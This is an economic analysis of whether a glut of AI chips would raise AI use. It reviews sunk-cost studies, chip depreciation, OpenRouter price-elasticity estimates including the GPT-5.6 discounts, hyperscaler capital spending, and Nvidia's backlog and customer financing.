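Ho and colleagues studied changes in each driver's use over time, which removes fixed differences between drivers, to address the objection that people who pay more for a car were already planning to drive more. The extra driving faded as the cars aged, and it faded faster where the sunk cost was higher, as their theory predicted. They also mention two field experiments, one on water treatment in Zambia and the other on mosquito nets in Kenya, in which what people had paid made no clear difference to whether they used the product.

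Basketball provides evidence about managers rather than consumers. *Sunk Costs in the NBA* (Staw and Hoang, 1995) tested whether teams gave more playing time to players on whom they had used an early draft pick. It covered players from the first two rounds of the 1980 to 1986 drafts and controlled for performance, injuries and trades. *Are Sunk Costs Irrelevant?* (Leeds, Leeds and Motomura, 2013) reports the size of the effect. In a player's second season, each place earlier in the draft brought 22.8 more minutes, so the first pick played about 638 minutes more than the twenty-ninth. By the fifth season the difference had fallen to 386 minutes. These differences are large, since few players exceed 3,000 minutes in a season.

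Camerer and Weber suspected that the effect had a sensible explanation. Coaches might reasonably expect more of early picks, or have weaker substitutes for them because bad teams pick first. They repeated the study on 229 players from the 1986 to 1991 drafts, this time accounting for an expert's pre-draft rankings, the quality of each player's substitute, and the price of the player's trading cards as a measure of popularity with fans. They had predicted that the effect would disappear, but it remained at about half the size and didn't last as long.

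Leeds and colleagues then studied 409 players drafted between 1995 and 2005. They compared late first-round picks with early second-round picks, because guaranteed money jumps between the rounds but ability hardly changes. The late first-round picks got no more playing time, and sometimes less. This is good evidence against an effect of guaranteed salaries, but weaker evidence against the original finding, because a test for a jump at one point can't detect an effect that builds gradually over the draft. The University of Guelph's *Highly Paid NBA Players Often Get More Court Time Than Deserved* (2019) describes a later study that used salaries instead of draft order. It found that when two players performed equally well, the better-paid one got slightly more playing time.

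Guenzel's study of corporate acquisitions is the strongest of this group. In some mergers, the buyer pays with a fixed number of its own shares. If the stock market rises between the signing and completion of the deal, the buyer ends up paying more, for reasons unrelated to the business it is acquiring. Guenzel compared deals from the same year that had different market movements over that period. A market return 8.5 percentage points higher, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles in his sample, lowered the rate at which companies later sold the acquired business by 8 to 9 per cent.

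Market movements that couldn't change the price, either because they came after completion or because the price was fixed in dollars, had no such effect. The effect shrank by 30 to 50 per cent once the chief executive who had made the acquisition left, so it seems to come largely from that person's attachment to the decision.

### How much of this applies to data centres?

The chief executives Guenzel studied are the closest match to the people who run AI companies, because they are professionals handling large sums and judging their own earlier decisions. But he measured whether companies kept businesses, not how intensively they used them. An owner already has good reason to keep an accelerator in use whenever its rent exceeds its running cost, so the sunk-cost fallacy can increase use only a little. At most, it might lead an owner to run some chips at a loss for a while.

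The mistake could matter more for decisions that involve new money. A company that has spent billions on AI might order more chips, or keep promoting an assistant that few people want, because stopping would mean admitting that the first billions were wasted. Guenzel's other results suggest that the largest companies are less prone to this, since he found a stronger effect among chief executives he judged less sophisticated, mainly because their firms were smaller. He also found a weaker effect in firms that were short of money, so hyperscalers should find it harder to keep spending to justify an old decision as they use up their cash.

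There can also be good reasons to stick with a costly project. Leeds and colleagues summarise an argument by McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) that high start-up costs may be a sign of high returns later, that a reputation for finishing projects encourages others to invest, and that a company which has spent most of its money may not be able to afford an alternative. All three could apply to a half-built data centre. For example, a cloud company that abandons a site may lose customers who were counting on it. A company's decision to finish a site is therefore, on its own, poor evidence of the sunk-cost fallacy.

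The theatre tickets are more like an AI subscription than like a data centre, because the subscriber has already paid for the month and the next question costs nothing extra. Ho and colleagues cite a study by Gourville and Soman (1998) of an athletic club whose members came most often in the month when they paid their half-yearly fee. If AI subscribers behave the same way, monthly billing would keep renewing their urge to get their money's worth. But that urge would come from what the subscriber paid, so it wouldn't depend on whether the provider had bought its chips or rented them.

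### Chips age quickly

Installed chips can raise AI use only while they stay in service. According to Fortune (2026), the steel mills and rail tracks of earlier booms lost their value over 40 to 45 years, whereas hyperscalers write off their chips over about five or six.

In the earlier case, owners have 1.5 million accelerators but buyers would pay full cost for only a million. If everyone stopped building and the equipment lasted 40 years, with ages evenly spread, the surplus third would take more than 13 years to retire. With a five-year life, it would take 20 months. That estimate is too optimistic for AI, because an industry that has been growing fast has younger equipment. If the stock of chips had been doubling every year, the surplus would take about three and a half years to retire. Rising demand could remove it much sooner, and growth of 50 per cent a year would absorb it within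 a year.

A short life also raises each chip's cost per hour. Epoch AI's gigawatt data centre costs about $13 billion a year if its servers and networking last three years and $7 billion if they last seven. In the worked example, a three-year life raises the cost to build from $1.54 an hour to $2.30, while the running cost stays at 40 cents. Rents can therefore fall further below full cost when chips have short lives, but for a shorter time.

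Chips rarely break, and operators retire them because better ones become available. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, cites a research cluster that replaced 0.36 per cent of its A100s a year and 0.82 per cent of its newer H100s. Google and Microsoft's clouds have retired older Nvidia chips after seven to nine years, in no case because the chips had stopped working. SemiAnalysis measured about 17 times as much output from the best-tuned version of a newer Nvidia system, the GB300, as from the best-tuned H100. If the newer chip rents for $3.40 an hour, a customer who cares only about the cost of a token would pay at most 20 cents an hour for the H100, which is less than the 40 cents an hour assumed above for running it. The difference is smaller for many jobs, and customers accept older chips while new ones are scarce. But once new chips are plentiful, the old ones can quite suddenly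 stop meeting the keep-running condition. *DumpsterCluster* found that chips lose value at an increasing rate as they age, and that by March 2026 a second-hand V100, released in 2018, cost $60.

Companies disagree about how long their chips will stay useful. According to Hudson Labs, Amazon cut the assumed life of its servers from six years to five, which added $1.4 billion to its 2025 expenses, while Meta extended the assumed life of most of its servers to 5.5 years. Rajgopal reports that the investor Michael Burry thinks the big technology companies assume too long a life and will understate their costs by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replies that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. The assumed life doesn't affect whether running a chip tomorrow is profitable, but it does change reported profits, which may affect how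 readily investors fund more chips.

The models that run on the chips lose value even faster. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, used weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between AI models. A leading model's share of revenue halved within 12 weeks of its launch period and fell by 96 per cent within a year. Newer models from rival companies took about four fifths of what it lost. Customers with long contracts probably switch more slowly, so these rates are likely too high for the market as a whole.

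Zhang and colleagues measured models, not hardware, but their results bear on what owners do with their chips. Developers seldom cut the price of an ageing model to win back the money they spent on training it. The list prices of models that can't be downloaded changed in only about 5 per cent of months. Developers typically stop serving a model after 16 months, and the chips are then free to run its successor. A chip that lasts five years can outlive three or four generations of models, so the pressure to keep using it lasts years longer than the pressure to recover the money spent on any one model.

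Data-centre buildings last longer than the chips inside them. An article in Fortune (2026) quotes a hyperscaler's accounts, which list non-cancellable data-centre leases of up to 25 years, while the equipment inside may have a useful life of only four. When that equipment is obsolete, the company still owes the rent and has a power connection. Epoch AI estimates that servers make up 60 per cent of the cost of a gigawatt data centre and running costs about a tenth, which leaves up to 30 per cent for networking, buildings and grid connections. A company already committed to some of those remaining costs can profitably install new chips at rental prices for computing power that would be too low to justify building a new data centre. Money spent in one boom can therefore raise AI use after the chips it bought are gone.

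## How much more AI is used when it gets cheaper?

An owner with spare chips can cut its price almost to running cost, but the cut raises AI use only if people buy more at the lower price. Economists measure that response with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one per cent. The simplest formula for demand treats the elasticity as constant:

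Q = A × p^(−ε)

Q is the amount of AI people buy, p is the price, ε is the elasticity, and A is the strength of demand, which grows as AI becomes more useful or better known. If capacity doubles while A stays the same, the price has to fall to 2^(−1/ε) times its old level for people to buy all of it. The table applies this to the earlier example of an accelerator with a full cost of $2.50 an hour, assuming the rent started at that level.

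| Elasticity | New price as a share of the old | New rent per hour | Change in total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | $0.63 | −50% |
| 1.1 | 53% | $1.33 | +7% |
| 2 | 71% | $1.77 | +41% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the number of chips would halve their owners' income. Below about 0.43, renting out every chip would push the rent below the 50 cents an hour it costs to run one, so owners would leave some idle. Rent would fall less if demand grew. If people wanted 50 per cent more AI at every price by the time capacity had doubled, rent would fall to 56 per cent of its old level at an elasticity of 0.5, and to 77 per cent at 1.1.

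Total spending rises after a price cut only if the elasticity, ε, is above one. The same threshold determines whether better software raises or lowers the demand for chips. If engineers double the tokens each chip produces and the price of a token halves, people use 2^ε times as many tokens, each of which needs half as much chip time. Demand for chips then falls by 29 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5, rises by 7 per cent at 1.1, and doubles at 2. Economists call such a rise the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's consumption of coal.

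### Estimates from a marketplace for tokens

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimated the elasticity from public records of OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, using only open-source models. Anyone with enough chips can host these models, and several companies often sell the same one at different prices, whereas closed models cost almost the same everywhere. The paper also uses records of individual firms' AI use on Microsoft's Azure cloud from July 2023 to June 2025, but to study how firms choose between models, not to estimate the elasticity.

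The data contain 32,539 observations, each giving the number of tokens that one host sold of one model on one day. With controls only for the date and for features such as speed, a 1 per cent lower price was associated with 0.55 per cent more tokens sold, an elasticity of 0.55. That figure is too low because better models cost more and also attract more users, which makes buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. Controlling for fixed differences between models raises the elasticity to 1.08. The paper's preferred estimate also controls for each host's usual advantage in selling a particular model, and for anything that affected all hosts of that model on a given day. It is 1.11, with a standard error of 0.22, so the data are consistent with values from about 0.7 to 1.5.

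Demirer and colleagues read an elasticity of 1.11 as evidence against a Jevons paradox, at least in the short run, although it seems to suggest one. A developer who switches to a cheaper host of the same model raises that host's sales without raising AI use. Some of the response isn't a buyer's decision, since OpenRouter's software can choose the host, partly on price. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect the elasticity of the whole market to be substantially smaller than 1.11, and so below one.

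In the abstract of the 2026 version, published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis rely only on OpenRouter data and no longer mention elasticities or the Jevons paradox. The 2025 paper called its estimates preliminary, so they are better treated as a first attempt than a settled result.

Other estimates from OpenRouter are no more certain. Zhang and colleagues put the elasticity at about 0.7 for a typical version of a model. They tried to isolate price changes unrelated to quality by using the arrival of cheap models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025, but rivals barely changed their prices. The same calculation gave similar answers for any eight-week period they tried, which means it was picking up the ordinary difference between expensive and cheap models. An elasticity of 0.7 is also hard to reconcile with how companies set prices, since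 a seller whose customers responded so little to price would earn more by charging more. Working backwards from profit margins, they get a price coefficient (roughly the elasticity for a model with a small market share) of 1.4 to 2. They conclude that the data can only put bounds on the true value.

Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, had the same problem, because only 0.02 per cent of the variation in prices came from individual models changing their price over time. He therefore grouped each company's models into three classes and followed the average price of each class, which also moves when customers switch between models within it. He estimated an elasticity of 0.78 if the market is twice the size of the use he observed and 1.10 if it is one and a half times, but the market's true size is unknown. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion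 tokens on the same platform, describes demand as inelastic overall but finds that people used some very cheap models for far more tasks.

Price also seems to matter less to these buyers than quality. Zhang and colleagues estimate that halving a model's price multiplies its share of use, relative to the alternatives outside their sample, by about 1.6, while making it one standard deviation more capable multiplies that share by about 15. Similarly, Anthropic reported in 2025 that its business customers' most common tasks tended to be the more expensive ones. Extra chips may therefore increase AI use more by helping developers train better models, which raises A in the formula, than by making existing models cheaper.

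### The GPT-5.6 discounts

A large price cut in the summer of 2026 was closer to an experiment. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 on 9 July in three versions: Sol (the most powerful), Terra, and Luna (the cheapest). OpenRouter sold Terra and Luna at half price from 27 July to 14 August. On 30 July, OpenAI also cut its list prices by 80 per cent for Luna and 20 per cent for Terra, which brought the total discounts on OpenRouter to 90 and 60 per cent.

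OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, published on 25 August, reports that daily use of Luna rose to 13.8 times its level in the weeks before the discount, which cut its price to a tenth. That implies an elasticity of ln 13.8 / ln 10, or about 1.14. Terra's use rose to 5.6 times its earlier level when its price fell to 40 per cent, which implies 1.88. Sol had no discount, and its use rose by 11 per cent. Dividing by Sol's growth, to remove whatever was lifting all three models, lowers the estimates to 1.09 and 1.77. The discount was only 50 per cent for the first three days, which biases these estimates somewhat downward.

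The more serious problem is that the comparison period was the launch, when hardly anyone had switched to the new models and use would have grown at any price. Sol corrects for this only if expensive and cheap models catch on at the same rate. OpenRouter also takes a percentage of what its customers spend, so it has an interest in showing that discounts work.

Luna and Terra gained mostly by replacing other models. They went from 0.7 to 7.8 per cent of all tokens on the platform, while rival developers lost 5.3 points and OpenAI's other models lost 1.9. Shares can't show whether people used more AI in total, but OpenRouter also reports that OpenAI's tokens nearly doubled while its share rose from 7.1 to 12.4 per cent, which implies that the platform's total grew by roughly a tenth. In Lisk's data for the previous autumn and winter, use grew by more than 4 per cent a week, which would have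 produced about the same increase without a discount. Judging by these rough figures, the discount probably led to little new use.

Use rose after the half-price offer ended, which is hard to explain with a price elasticity. OpenAI's list-price cuts remained, so both models cost twice as much as they had during the discount. Over the next six days, daily use was 1.38 times as high as it had been during the discount. In a thread on X, OpenRouter said this was "mostly thanks to a few whales", meaning very large customers. Only about 32 per cent of the more than 100,000 customers who had used the two models in the discount period kept using them. Perhaps the large customers had used the discount to test the models and then moved their main work over.

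### From one model to the whole market

A glut of chips would lower the price of many models at once, so users couldn't respond by switching from one model to another. They could only do more with AI, or use it in place of people or other software. The elasticity of demand for one model is therefore an upper limit on the elasticity for the whole market, as long as both are measured over the same period. If the market elasticity is 0.5 rather than 1.1, prices would have to fall by 75 per cent instead of 47 to fill a doubled capacity.

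The response to lower prices should be larger over several years. Zhang and colleagues estimate that buyers take five and a half weeks to make half of their eventual switch between models, because developers have to test a new model and adapt their software. By that estimate, a 19-day discount would have only about a third of its eventual effect by the time it ended. Redesigning a product or a department around cheap AI takes longer still. Demirer and colleagues say that their short-run result doesn't rule out a Jevons paradox over longer periods, and that firms' slow decisions about AI would be consistent with the huge growth in tokens.

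Comparing the growth in use with the fall in price does not give a believable long-run elasticity, because it attributes all the growth to cheaper tokens, when part of it came from better models, new kinds of software and OpenRouter's own rising popularity. Zhang and colleagues report that weekly use of OpenRouter rose from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. They also report that, over roughly the same period, the price of a given level of capability fell by 71 per cent a year, but the average price that customers paid fell by only 17 per cent a year, because they moved to better models. The comparison gives an elasticity of about 3 with the capability-adjusted price and about 19 with the average price.

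OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimate that the platform handles just under 1 per cent of the inference market. Its customers chose a service that makes switching easy. Large companies with negotiated contracts are mostly absent, as are people who pay for AI by the month. Subscribers' bills don't change when tokens get cheaper. Extra capacity reaches them as higher usage limits, longer answers or a better model, so elasticities estimated from token prices can't predict how much more they would use.

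### From cheaper chips to cheaper tokens

The elasticities above describe how buyers respond to the price of tokens, but a glut lowers the rent of chips, and how much of that saving reaches buyers depends on the seller. Zhang and colleagues use a median gross margin of 73 per cent, so serving a model costs its developer about 27 per cent of the price. If chips were the whole of that cost and rents halved, a developer that passed on exactly the dollars it saved would cut its price by 13.5 per cent. At an elasticity of 1.1, use would rise by about 17 per cent. A developer that kept the same percentage margin would halve its price, and use would more than double.

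A hardware glut would probably lower prices first for open-source models, whose hosts compete on price. Demirer and colleagues found that, weighted by use, open-source prices changed in 10.5 per cent of weeks and closed-model prices in 0.9 per cent. Developers of closed models more often pass on savings by releasing a better model at a similar price.

Chips also explain only part of why tokens get cheaper. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, divided the fall in the cost of tokens between hardware and everything else. Hardware's contribution was −0.9 per cent, and Du credits the rest to software and model design. For example, DeepSeek's V3 model activates only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) at a time. But the share credited to software and model design is whatever hardware doesn't explain, so it can also include anything Du didn't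 measure, such as shrinking profit margins. Shrinking margins are a real possibility because Du also dates a faster fall in prices to May 2024 and attributes it to competition.

The GPT-5.6 price cuts show how hard it is to separate these causes. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* credits engineering that lowered the cost of serving the model by 20 per cent and made token generation more than 15 per cent more efficient. Even if those gains don't overlap, together they save about 30 per cent, far less than the 80 per cent cut in Luna's price. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) points to pressure from cheaper Chinese models and to customers who had begun to care more about price. Spare chips could also have contributed, but to the extent that software explains the cut, hardware supply didn't cause the extra use.

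### What the extra use is worth

Someone who buys a chip-hour only after the price falls values it at no less than the new price but less than the old one. In the example at the start, with an elasticity of 1.1, doubling capacity lowers the rent from $2.50 to $1.33 an hour, and the extra use is worth an average of $1.79 an hour to the people who buy it. At an elasticity of 0.5 the average is $1.25, and at 2 it is $2.07. In each case, the average is less than the full cost of providing the extra use but more than the running cost.

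This holds only if buyers know what they are getting and are spending their own money rather than their investors'. Developers who switched to Luna from a rival model mostly replaced tokens they were already using, so their benefit was a lower bill or better answers for the same money. That benefit was much smaller than the rise in Luna's use suggests.

Some of the extra use also comes from using more tokens to do the same job. In Zhang and colleagues' model of the market, developers respond to a lower price by giving each task more reasoning and more steps. This may improve the result, but each additional step usually adds less than the one before. The least valuable use may still be serious work. Demirer and colleagues found that people using AI for legal work paid an average of 16 cents per million input tokens, compared with $1.40 for search-engine marketing. Legal users may have found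 that a cheap model was good enough.

When prices fall, buyers can also switch to better models instead of using more tokens. In 2025 the median score of the models that produced OpenRouter's tokens rose from 0.30 to 0.44 on a combined index of benchmark tests, while the average price stayed roughly constant. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis write that firms upgrade to more capable models as prices fall, in a passage of their journal article quoted in the newsletter post *LLMs werden radikal billiger*.

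## How much is being invested in AI hardware, and what is it responding to?

A glut makes AI cheaper only if companies build more hardware than they can rent out at prices that cover its full cost. Hyperscalers do most of the building, and their capital expenditure has risen eightfold since 2020. The yearly totals are from Vanguard, an American investment company, and the 2026 figure is partly a forecast.

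| Year | Capital expenditure ($ billion) | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 97 | |
| 2021 | 131 | +35% |
| 2022 | 159 | +21% |
| 2023 | 154 | −3% |
| 2024 | 241 | +56% |
| 2025 | 416 | +73% |
| 2026 | 777 | +87% |

Spending dipped in 2023, the first full year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and rose sharply in 2024. This timing suggests that companies were reacting to a product people already used, or to rivals who were reacting to it. But the totals also include ordinary computing equipment, so spending on AI chips may have started rising earlier while other spending fell.

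Investment has accelerated again this year. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) finds that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent just over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion of that, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). Figures in the next table are in billions of dollars.

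| Company | Spent, Q3 2026 | 2026 forecast in January | 2026 forecast in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | 200 | 220 |
| Google | 51.4 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | 140+ (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | 210.2 | 640+ | 720–740 |

The companies have told investors to expect them to spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely. The analyst forecasts that Vanguard collected also reach about $1.1 trillion in 2027, but then stay between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year until 2030.

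### What the totals include

The totals include more than AI hardware. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, spent $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion, and much of the rest paid for things like warehouses. Google spent most of its total on technical infrastructure. About 65 per cent of that went on servers and networking equipment, which Google generally expects to last six years, and 35 per cent went on data centres, which it expects to last seven to 40 years.

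Leases make the totals harder to compare. Fitzgerald counts Amazon's finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases, but Amazon's forecast of $220 billion covers only cash spending. Meta has agreed to pay a fifth of the $41 billion cost of two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will rent the sites from 2028 and 2029. Outside investors are paying the other $33 billion or so, which Meta doesn't report as its own spending while the sites are under construction. Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion when other companies delivered capacity late, so it seems to count some of the capacity it leases. Adding neoclouds' spending to Microsoft's could therefore count some of the same chips twice.

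Published figures also differ because analysts count different companies. Nvidia's estimate of nearly $800 billion for 2026 covers five hyperscalers, while Fitzgerald's covers four. But the choice of companies can't explain all of the differences. Fitzgerald's figures imply that his four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, more than Vanguard's $241 billion, yet his total for 2026 is lower than Vanguard's. In March, S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) put the plans of Amazon, Google and Microsoft at $495 billion, at least $20 billion below Fitzgerald's January figures for the same three companies. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so analysts have to estimate its spending for the calendar year.

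AI investment is hard to measure because national accounts put AI into broad categories such as computer equipment and software, and the big companies don't report AI costs and revenue separately, as Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*. They find that technology spending gave total US demand an exceptional boost in 2025 but added less to US output, because much of the hardware was imported.

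Higher prices also account for some of the rise in spending. S&P Global put the capital cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $25 billion to $30 billion, using September 2025 estimates, while Epoch AI's figure, used earlier, is $38 billion. In August 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang put it at $60 billion, up from about $30 billion five years before. At S&P Global's cost, $210 billion would buy seven or eight gigawatts, but at Huang's, only three and a half. The newer equipment does far more computing per watt, so neither dollars nor gigawatts measure computing capacity well.

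### How many chips are companies buying?

Nvidia's sales are the best public guide to its shipments, though it reports them in dollars rather than chips. Data-centre revenue rose from $51.2 billion in the quarter to October 2025, as reported at the time, to $89.0 billion in the quarter to July 2026 and $107.6 billion in the next quarter. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of the latest figure. The other $47.5 billion came from neoclouds, industrial companies and other businesses, almost three times as much as a year earlier.

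On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), chief financial officer Colette Kress said that each gigawatt of data centre can bring the company about $25 billion in revenue with Blackwell chips and $40 billion with the newer Vera Rubin. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion last quarter. If the remaining $87.6 billion all came from Blackwell, Nvidia shipped enough equipment that quarter for about four gigawatts, compared with about two a year earlier. The true figures are probably somewhat higher, since not every customer buys everything Nvidia offers for a site.

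These figures leave out chips that cloud companies design for themselves, such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. S&P Global reports that Anthropic alone had committed to using 500,000 Trainium chips to train its Claude models.

### Why companies commit years ahead

Huang told analysts in August that a company often has to secure land, power and a building shell two or three years in advance. S&P Global describes power as the main constraint on new capacity. Chips take more than a year from when Nvidia first orders parts. A cloud company therefore has to decide how much to build long before most customers know how much they will need.

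Suppliers commit early too. Between April and October 2026, Nvidia's commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion. Of the $279 billion it had committed by July, $92 billion was for the following six months and about $87 billion was for each of the next two years, according to its quarterly report. If Nvidia turned all $390 billion into products and sold them at its expected gross margin of about 72 per cent, sales would be roughly $1.4 trillion. It can cancel or reschedule some of these agreements, but only before it places firm orders. Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, more than four times its capital expenditure for all of 2026. They include energy and stock as well as computing equipment.

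Small errors in a growth forecast become large over three years. A company that expects demand to double every year will plan a site opening in three years for eight times today's demand. If demand grows by only 60 per cent a year, it will reach 4.1 times today's level, and half the site will be surplus. The company can make a smaller mistake with the chips because it orders them later. A year before the site opens, demand will be 2.6 times today's level. If the company still expects demand to double in the final year, it will order enough chips for 5.1 times today's demand, and a fifth of them will be surplus. Companies that commit to chips several years ahead, as Nvidia now does with its suppliers, give up part of that advantage.

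### Evidence that demand comes first

The best evidence for demand pull is cloud revenue, because customers have paid it. Chittum reports that Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026 and that revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud, grew by 48 per cent. Amazon expects AWS to grow by more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028. Some of this growth comes from storage and ordinary computing, and Amazon's Andy Jassy says customers who spend more on AI also buy more of those. The growth still reflects demand for what the companies are building, but only part of it is demand for accelerators.

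Companies also say repeatedly that they are short of capacity. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts in October that demand still exceeded supply. The $5 billion cut in Microsoft's spending forecast fits that account, because Microsoft blamed late deliveries rather than weak orders. In August Nvidia gave its first forecast for a full year ahead, about 70 per cent growth in revenue. Huang said that supply, rather than demand, set that figure (Gerut 2026, *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*). Nvidia's customers had forecast enough purchases to double its revenue, and Nvidia expects shortages to last at least until January 2028.

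Carpinelli and colleagues reach a similar view by a different method. They estimate that, at the utilisation and prices of late 2025, the services sold by new AI data centres could soon add about as much to US output as building the centres had been adding, and that the centres would quickly pay back their cost. These estimates depend on prices staying at that level, and a glut would lower prices.

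All this evidence is compatible with some supply push, since price cuts can fill data centres even in a glut. But it is harder to explain why a company with too many chips would keep ordering more at rising prices. Nvidia says that memory has become much more expensive and that its own price increases take effect in early 2027. Rents for installed chips, covered in the next section, are a more direct test.

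### How firm is the backlog?

A backlog is the value of signed contracts that the seller has not yet fulfilled. Nvidia puts the cloud industry's backlog at more than $2 trillion, which would cover more than two years of hyperscalers' spending at the 2026 rate. Those contracts would be strong evidence of demand if thousands of unrelated businesses had signed them.

A few AI companies account for much of the demand behind this investment. Amazon's contract with OpenAI alone is worth more than $100 billion. According to Nvidia, OpenAI has committed to or plans about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia equipment, which would cost $300 billion to $480 billion at $25 billion to $40 billion a gigawatt. Nvidia also expects about a quarter of its business next year, which would be roughly $175 billion, to come from AI labs whose purchases it supports with its own money or guarantees. It says the remaining chips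 will go to customers with good credit ratings or to companies those customers back. But some of those customers, including Microsoft and Amazon, rent chips to the same labs, so the labs' share of final demand is probably larger than a quarter. If one lab had to scale back, several companies would lose orders at once.

Backlogs can also count the same demand twice. Nvidia says hyperscalers rent capacity from neoclouds to supplement their own. When a lab signs a contract with a hyperscaler, and the hyperscaler rents the chips from a neocloud, both contracts count toward the industry's total backlog, although only one lab will use the chips.

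Shortages can also lead to what operations researchers call shortage gaming. A buyer that expects a supplier to deliver only part of every order has a reason to order more than it needs, or to place the same order with several suppliers and cancel the extras later. Suppose buyers need 1.2 million chips and suppliers can make 1 million. If every buyer inflates its order by half, suppliers see orders for 1.8 million and a shortage four times as large as the real one. If they expand to meet those orders, a third of their total capacity will have no buyer. Forss (2026), in *The AI infrastructure paradox*, warns that announced demand is a poor guide to durable investment for similar reasons.

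Duplicate orders are cheaper when buyers pay little in advance. Nvidia held $2.8 billion of customers' advance payments in July, about 3 per cent of one quarter's revenue, and it sometimes gives customers with good credit 90 days to a year to pay. Buyers can't duplicate everything, though, since a company that has already secured power and a building for its chips has little use for a second set. Customers' forecasts, such as those behind Huang's claim that demand would double, are probably the easiest numbers to inflate, because raising a forecast costs nothing. Companies don't publish data that would separate duplicate orders from real ones, so we may not learn how many there were until deliveries catch up and buyers start to cancel.

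### Building before the customers sign

Executives have said openly that they are willing to build too much. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told analysts in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting. This can be a sensible policy, as the example of a chip with a full cost of $2.50 an hour helps to show.

Suppose a chip costs a company $2.50 an hour and rents for $4.50 in a shortage and $1.50 in a glut. A company that is one chip short during a shortage misses $2 of profit an hour, and a company with one chip too many during a glut loses $1. The company therefore expects to profit from adding another chip as long as it thinks the chance of needing it is above one in three. If it follows this rule, it will have too many chips two times out of three, even if its forecasts are right on average. If all its rivals do the same, the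 glut will be deeper and the loss on each extra chip larger than it had assumed.

Executives can therefore invest ahead of likely demand without being careless, but their investment can still produce supply push in years when demand disappoints. The calculation also depends on the relative losses from missing out on AI and from idle chips. Pichai in effect judged that missing out would cost Google far more. If he is wrong, the company will build too much for as long as it can afford to.

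Meta is spending on AI that doesn't yet pay for itself. It told investors that Muse, its AI system, is very expensive to run, but that it expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, which would make Muse profitable once revenue has grown. Meta rents no computing power to outsiders, so it has no signed customers for this capacity. It is investing based on its own forecast that costs will fall and revenue will grow.

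In the rental market, lenders usually won't finance a data centre until a customer signs a long contract for its entire capacity. Nvidia has begun to take on part of that role for neoclouds by signing take-or-pay contracts for some of the capacity. These give the lender a minimum income to rely on, and Nvidia receives a share of rental income above the minimum. The agreements came to $36 billion in July 2026. The neocloud can offer the capacity to another customer at a better price, and Nvidia's commitment shrinks as others use it. Nvidia has also signed about $20 billion of leases, most lasting around 15 years, on data centres that it expects to pass on to other companies. Sites can therefore go ahead before their eventual users have signed contracts.

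### Suppliers who finance their customers

Nvidia has invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI labs, and in the summer it gave other buyers more time to pay. Tunguz (2026), in *NVIDIA's $108b Quarter*, calculates that Nvidia's average time to collect payment rose from 45 to 60 days in one quarter, after two years between 43 and 46. Revenue rose by 18 per cent that quarter and unpaid bills by 64 per cent. Tunguz links this to growing sales to companies less able than the hyperscalers to fund themselves. But Nvidia says the longer terms went to customers with good credit ratings that had placed large orders, so the terms may reflect those customers' bargaining power rather than financial weakness. Hyperscalers also regained the lead in the next quarter, when they provided about 60 per cent of the growth in Nvidia's data-centre revenue.

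The largest of these arrangements is a campus in Pike County, Ohio, which Nvidia and its partners agreed on in August 2026.

1. SB Energy, an energy company backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank, develops a site that can power about 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment, in nine phases. Nvidia expects the first to be ready in the year that starts in early 2028.
2. An affiliate of OpenAI leases the site for 20 years.
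3. OpenAI has no credit rating strong enough to reassure lenders, so Nvidia guarantees part of its rent and power payments, up to a total of $105 billion. Each phase of the guarantee generally takes effect when that phase's lease begins, and the amount shrinks as OpenAI pays. The guarantee ends if OpenAI earns a satisfactory rating.
4. In return, the site will host only Nvidia equipment, with limited exceptions.
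5. Filling the site once takes about 1.5 million GPUs, which would bring Nvidia $150 billion to $200 billion. That estimate comes from Kress, whom Peddie, in *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27*, quotes at length. Nvidia expects several rounds of new equipment over the 20 years.
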